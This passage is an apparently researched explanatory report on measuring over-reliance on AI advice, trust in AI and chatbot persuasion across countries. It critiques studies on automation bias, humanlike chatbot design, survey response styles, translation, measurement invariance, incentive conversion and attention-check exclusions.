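Here δ is the true difference between the two countries' effects and σ is the standard deviation of final opinions after adjusting for initial ones. With a σ of 15 points, detecting a 3-point difference between countries takes about 1,570 people in each, or 3,140 in total. Detecting a 3-point effect within a single country takes only about 780. A developer who can afford 3,000 participants can therefore measure the effect in one country precisely or detect a gap of about 3 points between two. Spreading the same sample over ten countries would leave 300 people in each, and a gap between any two would have to be at least about 7 points to be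 detected. That would have been just enough to detect the gap between the United States and Canada.

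## Do trust in AI and reliance on it vary between countries?

People in some countries say they trust AI much more than people in others do. This difference in attitude does not imply that they rely on AI more in practice or are more likely to accept its mistakes. Someone who trusts a system may still check its answers, and someone short of time may follow a system they distrust.

To measure reliance, experimenters give participants some right advice and some wrong advice, and count how often they follow each:

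over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice given

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice given

appropriate reliance = (right advice followed + wrong advice rejected) / all advice given

In this invented example, each group receives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Say they trust the system | 80% | 40% |
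| Right advice followed | 76 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All advice followed | 80% | 60% |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 40% |
| Appropriate reliance | 92% | 56% |

Group A trusts the system more than Group B does and follows more of its advice, but accepts a third as many mistakes because its members can usually tell good advice from bad. Group B follows 60% of the advice whether it is right or wrong. Group A would look like the group at risk in a trust survey, or in an experiment that counted only how often people followed advice.

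The measured rate of reliance also depends on the denominator. Some researchers divide the wrong advice that people followed by all the advice they received, which here gives 4% and 12%. Those figures would fall if the system made fewer mistakes, even if people were just as ready to accept wrong advice. Advice that matches what a participant already thought doesn't test reliance either, so many experimenters record a first answer, show the advice and then let the participant change the answer.

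### Stated trust in 47 countries

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG funded the work. The researchers divided the countries into 17 emerging and 30 advanced economies, using the International Monetary Fund's classification.

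| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Accept the use of AI | 84% | 65% |
| Use AI at least every few months | 80% | 58% |
| Have had training in AI | 50% | 32% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% |

AI use ranged from 92% in India and Nigeria to 43% in the Netherlands, but it also varied within the two groups of countries. Hungary and Romania had much lower use than most other emerging countries.

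About 1,000 people in each country took part online, recruited from research panels, with samples matched to national statistics on age, gender and region. Gillespie and colleagues note that people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries and that the samples in three were too urban. Half of all participants had a university education, and the researchers found more trust among people who were young, university-educated or well paid.

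Some of the gap could therefore come from who answers online surveys in poorer countries. Suppose that trust is 15 percentage points higher among graduates than among other people, and that graduates' share of a country's sample is 40 points too high. The sample would then overstate trust by 0.15 × 40 = 6 points, a third of the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies. Having too many graduates is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but online panels may also attract people who like technology. Differences in how people use rating scales could account for another part.

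Countries with higher AI use tended to have higher trust in it, but the results also show why a regulator should not assume that using AI makes people trust it. In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% over two years, while trust fell in most of the countries. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half to 75%.

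The survey's closest measure of reliance comes from its questions to employees. Two in three said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These answers cannot replace an experiment, because people who never check an AI system's output will not notice many of the mistakes they accept. The national figures measure how much people trust AI, so a developer could not use them to determine whether a warning label, for instance, would work equally well in Nigeria and the Netherlands.

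### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The largest of the behavioural experiments is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Automation bias means over-reliance on automated systems. Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of urban adults in China and Russia and of all adults in the other seven countries.

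Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten timed rounds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

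People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The study measured AI background with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other traits held constant, the estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

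With a curve of this shape, two countries with similar average backgrounds can have different predicted switching rates. The curve predicts a rate of 25% in a country where everyone has a middling background, but 18% in one where half the people have almost no background and half have a great deal. To adjust a result for experience with AI, an evaluator would need to know how that experience is distributed in each country.

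But the curve describes reliance in general, because the researchers counted switches towards right and wrong advice together. A separate analysis of accuracy partly supports their interpretation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The researchers did not assign people's level of experience, so other differences between experts and novices could also produce these patterns.

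For all its nine countries, the paper contains no results by country. Its statistical models have the form

switching = the country's own level + effects shared by all countries

The first term absorbs any difference between countries in how often people switched. The second sets the effects of AI background, trust and the description of the adviser to be the same in every country. The experiment therefore supports claims about the average across the nine countries, but doesn't show whether the countries differed in how often people switched or in treatment effects. Researchers should be able to test both with the data.

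*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original nine countries. In the easier rounds, where people could work out the right answer from the picture, the young civilians wrongly followed AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2% and 8.3%.

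By contrast, the two groups hardly differed in how often they rejected correct advice, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. They report rates of 45.1% and 44.4% of all trials, which probably greatly overstate under-reliance. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The researchers counted 1,592, so they appear to have included trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected it. Otherwise, if about half the advice was correct, people would have rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice.

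The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested, whereas this description made almost no difference to the young civilians. This suggests that the groups differ in how they respond to a treatment as well as in how often they switch. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the cadets' better judgement. However, the cadets came from one country and the civilians from nine, and the civilians took part in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of nationality or three more years of experience with AI.

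### Drone operators in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, report both trust and behaviour for students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. They recruited 120 students at one university in each country. The students supervised five simulated drones while an automated target finder marked suspected targets in blurry pictures. A red border meant a target was likely, yellow meant it was uncertain and green meant it was unlikely. Students could attack or declare the scene safe immediately, or wait three seconds for a sharper picture before deciding.

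The researchers made yellow warnings right 80% of the time for half the students and 20% of the time for the other half. Each student also worked through one session with slow drones and one with drones that moved twice as fast, which gave them more decisions to make.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation before the task (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Checked the sharper picture | 48% | 51% | 42% |
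| Decided correctly | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| After the system's first mistake: | | | |
| followed it and was right, or rejected it and was right | 53% | 55% | 39% |
| followed it and was wrong | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| rejected it and was wrong | 11% | 11% | 15% |

The Turkish students trusted automation least, yet checked it least and accepted its mistakes most often after the first failure. Overall, they agreed with its red and yellow alerts about as often as the other students did. This resembles the invented example above, in which people with less trust accepted more mistakes because they were worse at telling right advice from wrong. The last three rows are shares of all the decisions examined. The over-reliance rates would be higher because their denominator includes only wrong advice.

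These are differences in levels. The main treatment worked in the same direction in all three countries, with students trusting the more reliable target finder more. Some other effects did differ. Taiwanese students checked more often when the system was reliable (55% of decisions) than when it was not (47%), while Americans and Turks checked slightly less often when it was reliable. Faster drones raised accuracy by about four percentage points in Taiwan and Turkey but lowered it by two in the United States. Direct tests showed that both of these differences between countries were small but statistically significant.

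Students from one university are a weak basis for conclusions about a country. Chien, Lewis and Sycara accept in a companion study, *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, that the student groups may have differed in computer skills or experience with automation for reasons unrelated to national culture. If the Turkish students found the pictures harder to judge, they would have missed more of the system's mistakes regardless of their attitudes. The experiment also predates modern chatbots, which give reasons for their advice instead of drawing a coloured border.

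### Games with AI in Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) studied whether people treat an AI partner as well as a human one. They recruited 600 people in Japan through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing in 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from their earlier study. Each participant played one game for small sums of money with either a human or an AI agent.

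In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. The AI agent cooperated about as often as people in the same country and role had.

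| Share who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player: Japan | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, first player: United States | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player: Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player: United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: United States | 49% | 36% |

The clearest difference is among second players, who already knew that their partner had cooperated. Replacing the person with an AI agent reduced cooperation by 41 percentage points in the United States and by 10 in Japan. Karpus and colleagues tested this difference in treatment effects with an interaction term, which the DeepMind manipulation study lacked. The ratio between the two countries' odds ratios was 3.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 10.6). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference was in the same direction,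 but it could have been due to chance among players who expected cooperation, the group in which the researchers looked for exploitation.

Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan do not exploit AI agents, but their data do not support a claim that strong. The 10-point drop among Japanese second players was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval includes a substantial drop. The data support a smaller effect in Japan much better than they support no effect. The two samples also came from different platforms, and about half of the people who started the Japanese study did not complete it. A general difference between the platforms, such as one having more generous members, would affect cooperation with people and AI alike, so it could not easily explain the smaller effect in Japan.

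The first players are more relevant to a safety evaluator, because they had to decide whether to depend on the AI agent. Nearly the same share chose to do so in Japan (79%) as in the United States (78%). The countries differed in how people treated an AI agent that had trusted them, and Japanese players who had exploited one reported much more guilt than Americans who had done so (2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6). This difference in treatment bears on how drivers will behave towards self-driving cars, but has little to do with whether people accept a chatbot's mistakes.

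### Does a more humanlike chatbot win more trust?

Many people worry that chatbots with human names and warm manners will lead users to trust them too much. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* describes two studies of this. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, then rated how humanlike it seemed from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. This is a difference in average ratings, and most of the countries had only 100 participants.

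The second study was the experiment with 400 people in each of six countries. The researchers varied two features of the chatbot separately, which made four versions. The humanlike versions had a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times. The sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted their style to the user's. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the chatbot and played a trust game in which they could send it up to 100 points. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return.

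Across all six countries, people rated the version with both features 0.39 points more humanlike on the five-point scale than the version with neither. They also engaged with it more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they sent almost exactly the same number of points to both versions, and further tests ruled out all but small average effects on this measure of trust.

The researchers then estimated the effects in each country. In Brazil, the humanlike versions increased self-reported trust and engagement, and more people saw the chatbot as a potential friend. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but a businesslike manner lowered self-reported trust, the wish to use the chatbot again and the sense that it could be a friend. They therefore argue that the same design can build trust in one country and undermine it in another, and that rules for humanlike AI should account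 for culture.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion firmly. Each version had about 100 participants per country, so a comparison within one country had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.40 standard deviations. The threshold for detecting a difference between two countries' effects is higher, at about 0.56. An effect of 0.25, like the one on engagement, could exist in all six countries and still be statistically significant in only one or two of them.

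The study also produced 108 estimates, from three comparisons for each of six outcomes in six countries, and chance alone would make about five of them significant. The researchers do not report a test of whether effects differed between countries, and they call the country results exploratory. The opposite results in Brazil and Japan are a good reason to run a larger experiment in those two countries, but a regulator could not yet use them to justify different design rules for each.

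The overall result on trust is more secure, but it may not apply to reliance on advice. Participants showed trust by sending points to a chatbot, which is different from following its advice, and none of them received wrong advice. A humanlike manner might not change trust in a game but still discourage people from checking a medical answer.

### Why might countries differ?

Researchers most often explain these results by cultural values. Chien and colleagues divided the countries they studied into "dignity", "face" and "honour" cultures, which differ in where people's sense of worth comes from. The theory correctly predicted that Americans would start with the most trust. It also predicted that Turkish students would monitor the automation more closely than Americans, because honour cultures are wary of betrayal, but they monitored it less.

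Japan shows how easily a cultural explanation can fit any result. Writers on technology have long suggested that Japanese people are more accepting of machines because their religious traditions attribute spirits to objects. Japanese participants treated people and AI equally in the games run by Karpus and colleagues, which seems to fit this explanation, but the Japanese reaction to the humanlike chatbot does not. The researchers in the chatbot study suggest instead that familiarity with humanlike machines has made Japanese users sensitive to inauthenticity. To test such explanations, researchers would have to measure how strongly each participant holds the relevant value and predict its effect in advance. If the value matters, it should also predict differences in behaviour within one country.

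Experience with AI is easier to measure. Horowitz and Kahn recorded it for each person in nine countries, so they could compare people with the same AI background in different countries, such as France and South Korea. If reliance still differed, experience as they measured it could not fully explain the difference. The evidence on the effect of experience is mixed so far. Experience predicted reliance in their experiment, but in the ten-country study, people who had used AI more did not find the chatbot any more humanlike.

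People may also judge AI by the human help they would otherwise get. A patient who waits months to see a doctor has more reason to accept a chatbot's diagnosis than one who can see a doctor tomorrow. This would produce high trust in poorer countries even if values did not differ. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people followed a well-trained human analyst more often than a well-tested AI, but followed an AI still in testing more often than a human still in training, which suggests that the alternative matters. Repeating that comparison for medical or legal advice, in countries with good and poor services, would test the explanation.

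Finally, the system itself may work less well in some languages. Wrong answers reach people at a rate that depends on the system, and people accept them at a rate that depends partly on themselves:

share of all answers that are wrong and accepted = error rate × over-reliance rate

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers 5% of the time in English and 15% in Swahili, and speakers of both languages are equally credulous, following 40% of the wrong answers they get. English speakers would then accept a wrong answer in 2% of cases and Swahili speakers in 6%. How often the chatbot is wrong may also affect how often people follow its wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were constantly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Swahili speakers who often saw mistakes might therefore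 check more, which would offset some of the difference.

Differences in how well an AI performs in each language cannot explain the results of the aircraft and drone experiments, because the experimenters fixed how often the advice was right. Such differences could have affected the humanlike design study, where GPT-4o conversed live in each country's language while following instructions written in English. For example, a warm manner may have sounded natural in Portuguese but stilted in Japanese.

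An evaluator could separate the user's contribution from the system's by running two tests in each country. In the first test, participants would receive the same translated answers with the same planted mistakes, which would show whether over-reliance differs between countries. If each person saw one planted mistake, about 350 people per country would be enough to detect a difference between over-reliance rates of 30% and 40%. In the second test, participants would put the same questions to the live system in their own language, which would show how many wrong answers they receive and accept. If participants in a country did well on the first test but badly on the second, the developer would need to improve the model's performance in that language before trying to make users more careful.

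## Can survey answers from different countries be compared?

People in two countries can trust AI equally but answer surveys differently. Suppose that in Country A, 30% of people disagree with the statement "I trust AI systems", 40% are neutral and 30% agree, and nobody feels strongly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average is 3.0. People in Country B hold the same views, but half of them, spread evenly over the three groups, choose an answer one step closer to "strongly agree" than their real view. Their average is 3.5, and 50% of them agree with the statement. This false gap of 20 percentage points is about as large as the 18-point gap in trust that Gillespie and colleagues found between emerging and advanced economies.

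Researchers call a habit of answering that is independent of a question's content a response style, and they call the tendency to agree acquiescence. Adding a reverse-worded statement, such as "I distrust AI systems", exposes it:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for "I trust AI systems" | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Average for "I distrust AI systems" | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| The same, turned round (6 minus the answer) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
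| Average of the first and third rows | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In Country B, the neutral people with the habit, a fifth of the population, agree with both statements. The size of the tendency is

(average for the statement + average for its reverse − 6) / 2

which is 0 in Country A and 0.5 in Country B. The method requires true opposites. "AI gives useful advice" and "AI makes serious mistakes" would not do, because a thoughtful person could agree with both.

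Other habits are harder to correct for. People with an extreme response style prefer the ends of a scale, which pushes a country's average further in whichever direction opinion already leans. People with a midpoint style prefer the middle, which pulls the average back toward it. Reverse-worded statements don't correct for either style, because reversing the score leaves an extreme answer extreme and a middle answer in the middle. People also shade their answers to look good, a habit called social desirability. Employees may exaggerate their use of AI where it seems modern and hide it where it seems like cheating.

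### How large are the differences?

The management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing compared 26 countries in a study first published in 2006. She did not cover social desirability, but she found large differences in all the other styles. According to *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017), people in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japan had the least agreement, the most disagreement and the most midpoint answers of the 26 countries.

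In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues report data on 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Participants responded to 19 statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Ten statements were worded in one direction and nine in the opposite direction, so someone without a tendency to agree should average about 3.5.

| | Average answer | Answers of 1 or 6, out of 19 |
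|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3.42 | 5.0 |
| United Kingdom, urban | 3.46 | 4.0 |
| United States, Colorado | 3.49 | 5.3 |
| Japan, mainland | 3.50 | 3.8 |
| Namibia, Damara | 3.64 | 8.5 |
| Peru, urban | 3.86 | 1.7 |
| Malaysia | 3.93 | 3.0 |
| Peru, rural | 4.01 | 6.9 |
| Philippines, Muslim | 4.03 | 4.9 |

The half-point shift in the invented example is therefore realistic, though near the top of the range. Differences between groups accounted for about a quarter of the variation in each style, and differences between individuals accounted for the rest.

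Such figures are not a sound basis for a fixed correction for each country. The researchers recruited through their own social networks, community groups and students' relatives, so the groups do not represent nations. The two Peruvian groups differ more in extreme answers than most pairs of countries do. Japan, which had the least agreement in Harzing's study, does not stand out in this one. The results also depend on the question format. When Smith and colleagues asked participants how closely they resembled people in short descriptions, a group's level of agreement was barely correlated with its level on the ordinary scale (0.11). Extreme answering was much more consistent across the two formats (0.83). Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, likewise found that national differences in response style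 change with the format of the questions.

In persuasion experiments, removing acquiescence from the answers could also remove some of the real persuadability that evaluators want to study. Groups whose culture favours being receptive to other people's influence agreed more on the ordinary scale, so acquiescence might partly reflect persuadability. The evidence is mixed, because within each group, individuals who described themselves as more receptive did not agree more.

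### Does measuring a change solve the problem?

Most persuasion experiments ask for an opinion before and after a conversation. A simple model of an answer on a scale from 0 to 100 is

recorded answer = 50 + s × (opinion − 50) + b

Here b is a constant bias, such as a tendency to agree, and s measures how much of the scale a person uses. If neither changes during the experiment, subtracting the first answer from the second leaves s × (change of opinion). The constant bias disappears, but the stretching or compression does not. For someone whose opinion really moves from 40 to 60:

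| | Before | After | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Adds 10 points to every answer | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Halves every distance from the midpoint | 45 | 55 | 10 |

A constant bias can also distort measured changes near the end of the scale. If the person in the second row really moved from 75 to 95, their answers would be 85 and 100, because the scale stops at 100, and the measured change would be 15 points instead of 20. A country with a strong tendency to agree could therefore seem harder to persuade simply because its people's answers start closer to the top.

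Subtracting a control group's change doesn't correct for compression, which shrinks the effect and the standard deviation of the answers in the same proportion. Researchers can correct for it by dividing each country's effect by that standard deviation, but this creates a false difference if opinions really are more varied in one country. A wish to please the researcher may also not be constant, because participants who guess that the chatbot was supposed to persuade them can act on that guess only in their second answer.

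Response styles affect some outcomes more than others. In DeepMind's manipulation experiments, people "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. On a 0-to-100 scale, someone who halves every distance from the midpoint never answers above 75. If their first recorded answer was 55, they would need to reach 77.5, so they could never count as having strengthened their view, however persuaded they were. "Changing sides" only required crossing the midpoint, which halving the distances does not affect. Indian participants strengthened their views less often than the others, and avoiding the ends of the scale would explain that. However, Harzing found that Chinese respondents avoided the ends and favoured the middle, while Indians mostly did the opposite. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because response styles vary so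 much with the sample and format.

### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

When people rate themselves, they may compare themselves with the people around them. A daily chatbot user might call their own use "heavy" in a village where few people have tried one and "moderate" in an office where everybody has. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect. It could distort answers to any question about how skilled, careful or dependent on AI people are, including the self-ratings of ability to use AI in the 47-country survey.

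Anchoring vignettes can reveal differences in how people in different countries use a rating scale. Participants rate themselves and a few fictional people, who are described identically in every country. For a study of AI, a vignette might read, "Maria asks a chatbot about a rash, then checks its answer with a pharmacist." If people in two countries rate their own trust in AI at 4 out of 5, but those in the first country rate Maria's trust at 2 and those in the second rate it at 4, the first group places itself two points above Maria and the second places itself level with her. Comparing only the average self-ratings would miss this difference.

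In surveys, people in poorer countries tend to describe themselves as more conscientious (organised, responsible and hard-working) than people in richer ones. To investigate why, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, used data from 2,965 students in 22 samples who rated themselves and 30 fictional people described in vignettes. An earlier analysis of the same data had given only modest support to the reference-group effect, so the researchers looked at extreme answers instead. Samples that rated the fictional people more extremely also tended to rate themselves as more conscientious, with a correlation of 0.70. This makes sense because the average self-rating in nearly every sample was on the favourable side of the scale, where a preference for extremes raises the average.

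After the researchers adjusted for extreme and neutral answering, Hong Kong rose 11 places in the ranking and Germany 8, while Malaysia fell 7. The correlation between conscientiousness and national income shrank from −0.71 to −0.33. If a similar adjustment applied to trust in AI, the ranking of countries could change considerably. But Mõttus and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could be reversed, with life in a conscientious society leading people to judge others more sharply. They could not settle this because their only measure of conscientiousness was people's ratings of themselves.

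Researchers who use vignettes also have to assume that everyone understands the fictional person in the same way, and that respondents judge themselves by the standard they apply to that person. A character who checks with a pharmacist may seem distrustful of AI in one country and ordinarily polite in another. The main practical drawback is that vignettes make the questionnaire longer. The researchers think that five or fewer might be enough to measure response styles, and that only part of each sample needs to answer them.

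### Translation and the choice of language

Even a correct translation can change the strength of an answer. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) cites an experiment in which English speakers rated the strength of "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87, while Japanese speakers rated the equivalent Japanese words at 91 and 101. The Japanese word for "good" was stronger than the English "very good", so a Japanese speaker might choose a lower option than an English speaker with the same opinion.

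The usual safeguard is back-translation. One person translates the questionnaire, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the two discuss any discrepancies. This catches errors of meaning but could easily miss a difference in how strong a word is, because the Japanese word for "good" would still come back as "good". Harzing and colleagues later added group discussions in which bilingual students went through each questionnaire sentence by sentence. These took at least three hours for each language, and up to eight for Japanese or Chinese.

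Cognitive interviews can find problems that back-translation might miss. The researcher asks a few people in each country to explain what they think a question means and how they chose their answer. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar exercise before a six-country survey about AI, in which people who had spent most of their lives in the countries concerned walked through the questions. The exercise showed that in Japan, a request for a "story" about AI could mean either a factual event or a rumour. However, researchers cannot use a handful of interviews to measure how much such problems change a country's average.

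Testing everyone in English avoids translation but creates a different bias. In *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (Harzing, 2004), university students in 14 non-English-speaking countries answered the same questions in either English or their own language, assigned as randomly as possible. Students answering in their own language differed from British students in 51 comparisons on cultural values, and the language of the questionnaire made a significant difference in 25 of these. For neutral questions about why students had chosen a course, it did so in only 5 of 21. Harzing later found that countries also look more alike when people answer in English. An evaluation that recruits only fluent English speakers on Prolific may therefore understate differences between countries, and it also excludes everyone who speaks no English.

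Translation cannot account for all the differences in response style. Students in Hong Kong and Beijing used the same Chinese version of the vignettes and still differed in how often they gave extreme answers.

### Testing whether a scale works the same way everywhere

If a survey measures trust with several questions, researchers can test for measurement invariance, which means that the scale measures the same thing in the same way in every group. They assume that each answer follows

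answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when a person's trust rises by one unit, and the intercept is the answer expected from someone whose trust is zero on the model's scale. The test has three steps:

| What must be equal across countries | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|
| Structure: the same questions belong together | Whether the attitude has the same components |
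| Loadings as well | Associations and treatment effects |
| Intercepts as well | Average levels |

Comparing levels between two countries requires all three steps, because the difference between their average answers includes any difference in intercepts. Two steps are enough for comparing treatment effects, as long as the treatment does not change how people understand the questions. The intercept cancels in a treatment effect, which leaves the loading times the change in trust.

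At each step, researchers force more of the model's numbers to be equal across groups and check how much worse the model fits. A common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, has a maximum of 1, and a drop of more than 0.01 usually counts as failure. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) applied the test to a scale of how critically people use AI, comparing men with women. The index changed by no more than 0.002 at either step, so the scale passed.

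Tests of comparability are harder to pass between countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested a scale of support for military AI in nine countries. When the researchers treated support as a single attitude, requiring equal loadings across countries lowered the fit index by 0.002, and also requiring equal intercepts lowered it by another 0.015. They could therefore compare what predicts support in each country, but they advise caution in comparing average support. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, found nearly identical results when it kept only the 170 of 192 components with enough answers in every country. It notes that this does not establish that the questions work the same way in every language.

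Established political surveys have the same problem. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) notes that one widely used measure of support for liberal democracy failed the intercept step across sixty countries. It recommends treating its country figures on social liberalism as a ranking rather than a measurement. Even rankings may be fragile, given how far Hong Kong moved after one adjustment. Gaps within a country, such as the one between graduates and school-leavers, are less vulnerable to this problem because both groups answered the same questionnaire.

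Passing all three steps does not rule out acquiescence. If every statement expresses trust, all the loadings are equal and people in one country add half a point to every answer, the data look exactly as they would if those people trusted AI more. The data therefore pass the test, and the difference appears in the results as a difference in trust. Only reverse-worded statements could separate the two explanations. Researchers also cannot run the test on a single question, such as the ten-country study's rating of how humanlike a chatbot seemed.

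### Changing the form of the answer

Harzing and colleagues compared business students in 16 countries who answered on five-point scales with a later group who used seven-point scales. Midpoint answers fell from 21% to 13%, and extreme answers from 28% to 23%. Countries also differed less in how often students gave each of these kinds of answer. Agreement exceeded disagreement by about 57 percentage points in both groups, so a longer scale does little to reduce acquiescence. The two groups also differed in age and answered partly different questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of scale length less well than an experiment would.

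Ranking removes all these habits, since nobody can rank everything first. An evaluator could ask people to rank a chatbot, a doctor, a search engine and a friend as sources of medical advice. The answers would show whether people prefer the chatbot to the doctor, but not whether they trust either. Another remedy is to subtract each person's average answer across the whole questionnaire. But if all the questions are about trust in AI, this removes differences in people's overall trust along with differences in how they answer surveys.

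Behaviour is often a better outcome to measure than survey answers, since whether someone follows wrong advice doesn't depend on what "somewhat agree" means. But behavioural measures can need adjusting too. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* measured engagement partly by the length of people's messages. Languages differ in how many words or word fragments they need to say the same thing, so the researchers describe rescaling the figures within each country, with the participant whose messages were shortest on average at 0 and the one whose messages were longest at 1. That puts languages on a common scale but lets one talkative person change a country's result. Suppose a design adds 10 word fragments to the average message. If the shortest and longest averages are 100 fragments apart, the effect is 0.10, but if one person increases the range to 400,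 it is 0.025.

### How much is the same bonus worth?

Many behavioural measures use money, and no conversion makes a bonus equal in every respect. Take an American bonus of $3, which an average worker earns in six minutes at $30 an hour. In an invented second country, a dollar exchanges for 80 crowns, goods that cost $1 in America cost 20 crowns, and the average wage is 200 crowns an hour. An evaluator could match the bonus in three ways:

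| Bonus in the second country | Buys as much as | Working time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 240 crowns (equal at the exchange rate) | $12 | 72 minutes |
| 60 crowns (equal purchasing power) | $3 | 18 minutes |
| 20 crowns (equal working time) | $1 | 6 minutes |

With 240 crowns, participants in the second country give up far more by donating the bonus, so a lower donation rate would not show that the AI persuaded them less. Converting by purchasing power is fairer, but the bonus is still three times as large relative to their wages. Official price comparisons also describe an average household, whereas online participants may live in expensive cities or want to buy imported phones. The same problem affects DeepMind's bonuses, which differed in value at exchange rates, and the points in the humanlike-chatbot study, which participants exchanged for money at a different rate in each country.

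Participation fees also matter because they affect who volunteers. Tahaei and colleagues paid participants $5 in all six countries and point out that $10 an hour is not equivalent pay in the United States and Chile.

An evaluator could randomly offer people in each country either 60 or 240 crowns, or the local equivalents, instead of searching for the perfect conversion. If the AI's effect is about the same with both sums, the choice of conversion hardly matters. If the effect differs, the evaluator at least knows how much of a gap between countries the stakes could explain.

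### Who remains after attention checks?

Researchers usually discard careless participants, but the same rule can remove different people in different places. Imagine two countries where half the participants are graduates. A chatbot moves graduates by 4 points and everyone else by 8, so the true average effect is 6 in both. In the first country, an attention check removes 10% of each group and the measured effect stays at 6. In the second, an awkward translation makes the check harder to read, and it removes 10% of graduates but 70% of the others. Of every 100 people, 45 graduates and 15 others remain:

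(45 × 4 + 15 × 8) / 60 = 5

The countries now appear to differ by a point. Checking attention before random assignment would not restore the missing people. Recruiting replacements until the sample is full makes the problem harder to see, because both countries end up with the same number of participants.

The humanlike-chatbot researchers recruited in this way for their ten-country study. They excluded 481 people to reach a sample of 1,100: 342 failed an attention check, 32 gave unusable written answers and 107 failed the panel company's quality standards. They report these exclusions only as totals across all countries, but they released the excluded people's conversations, so others could examine whether exclusions differed between countries.

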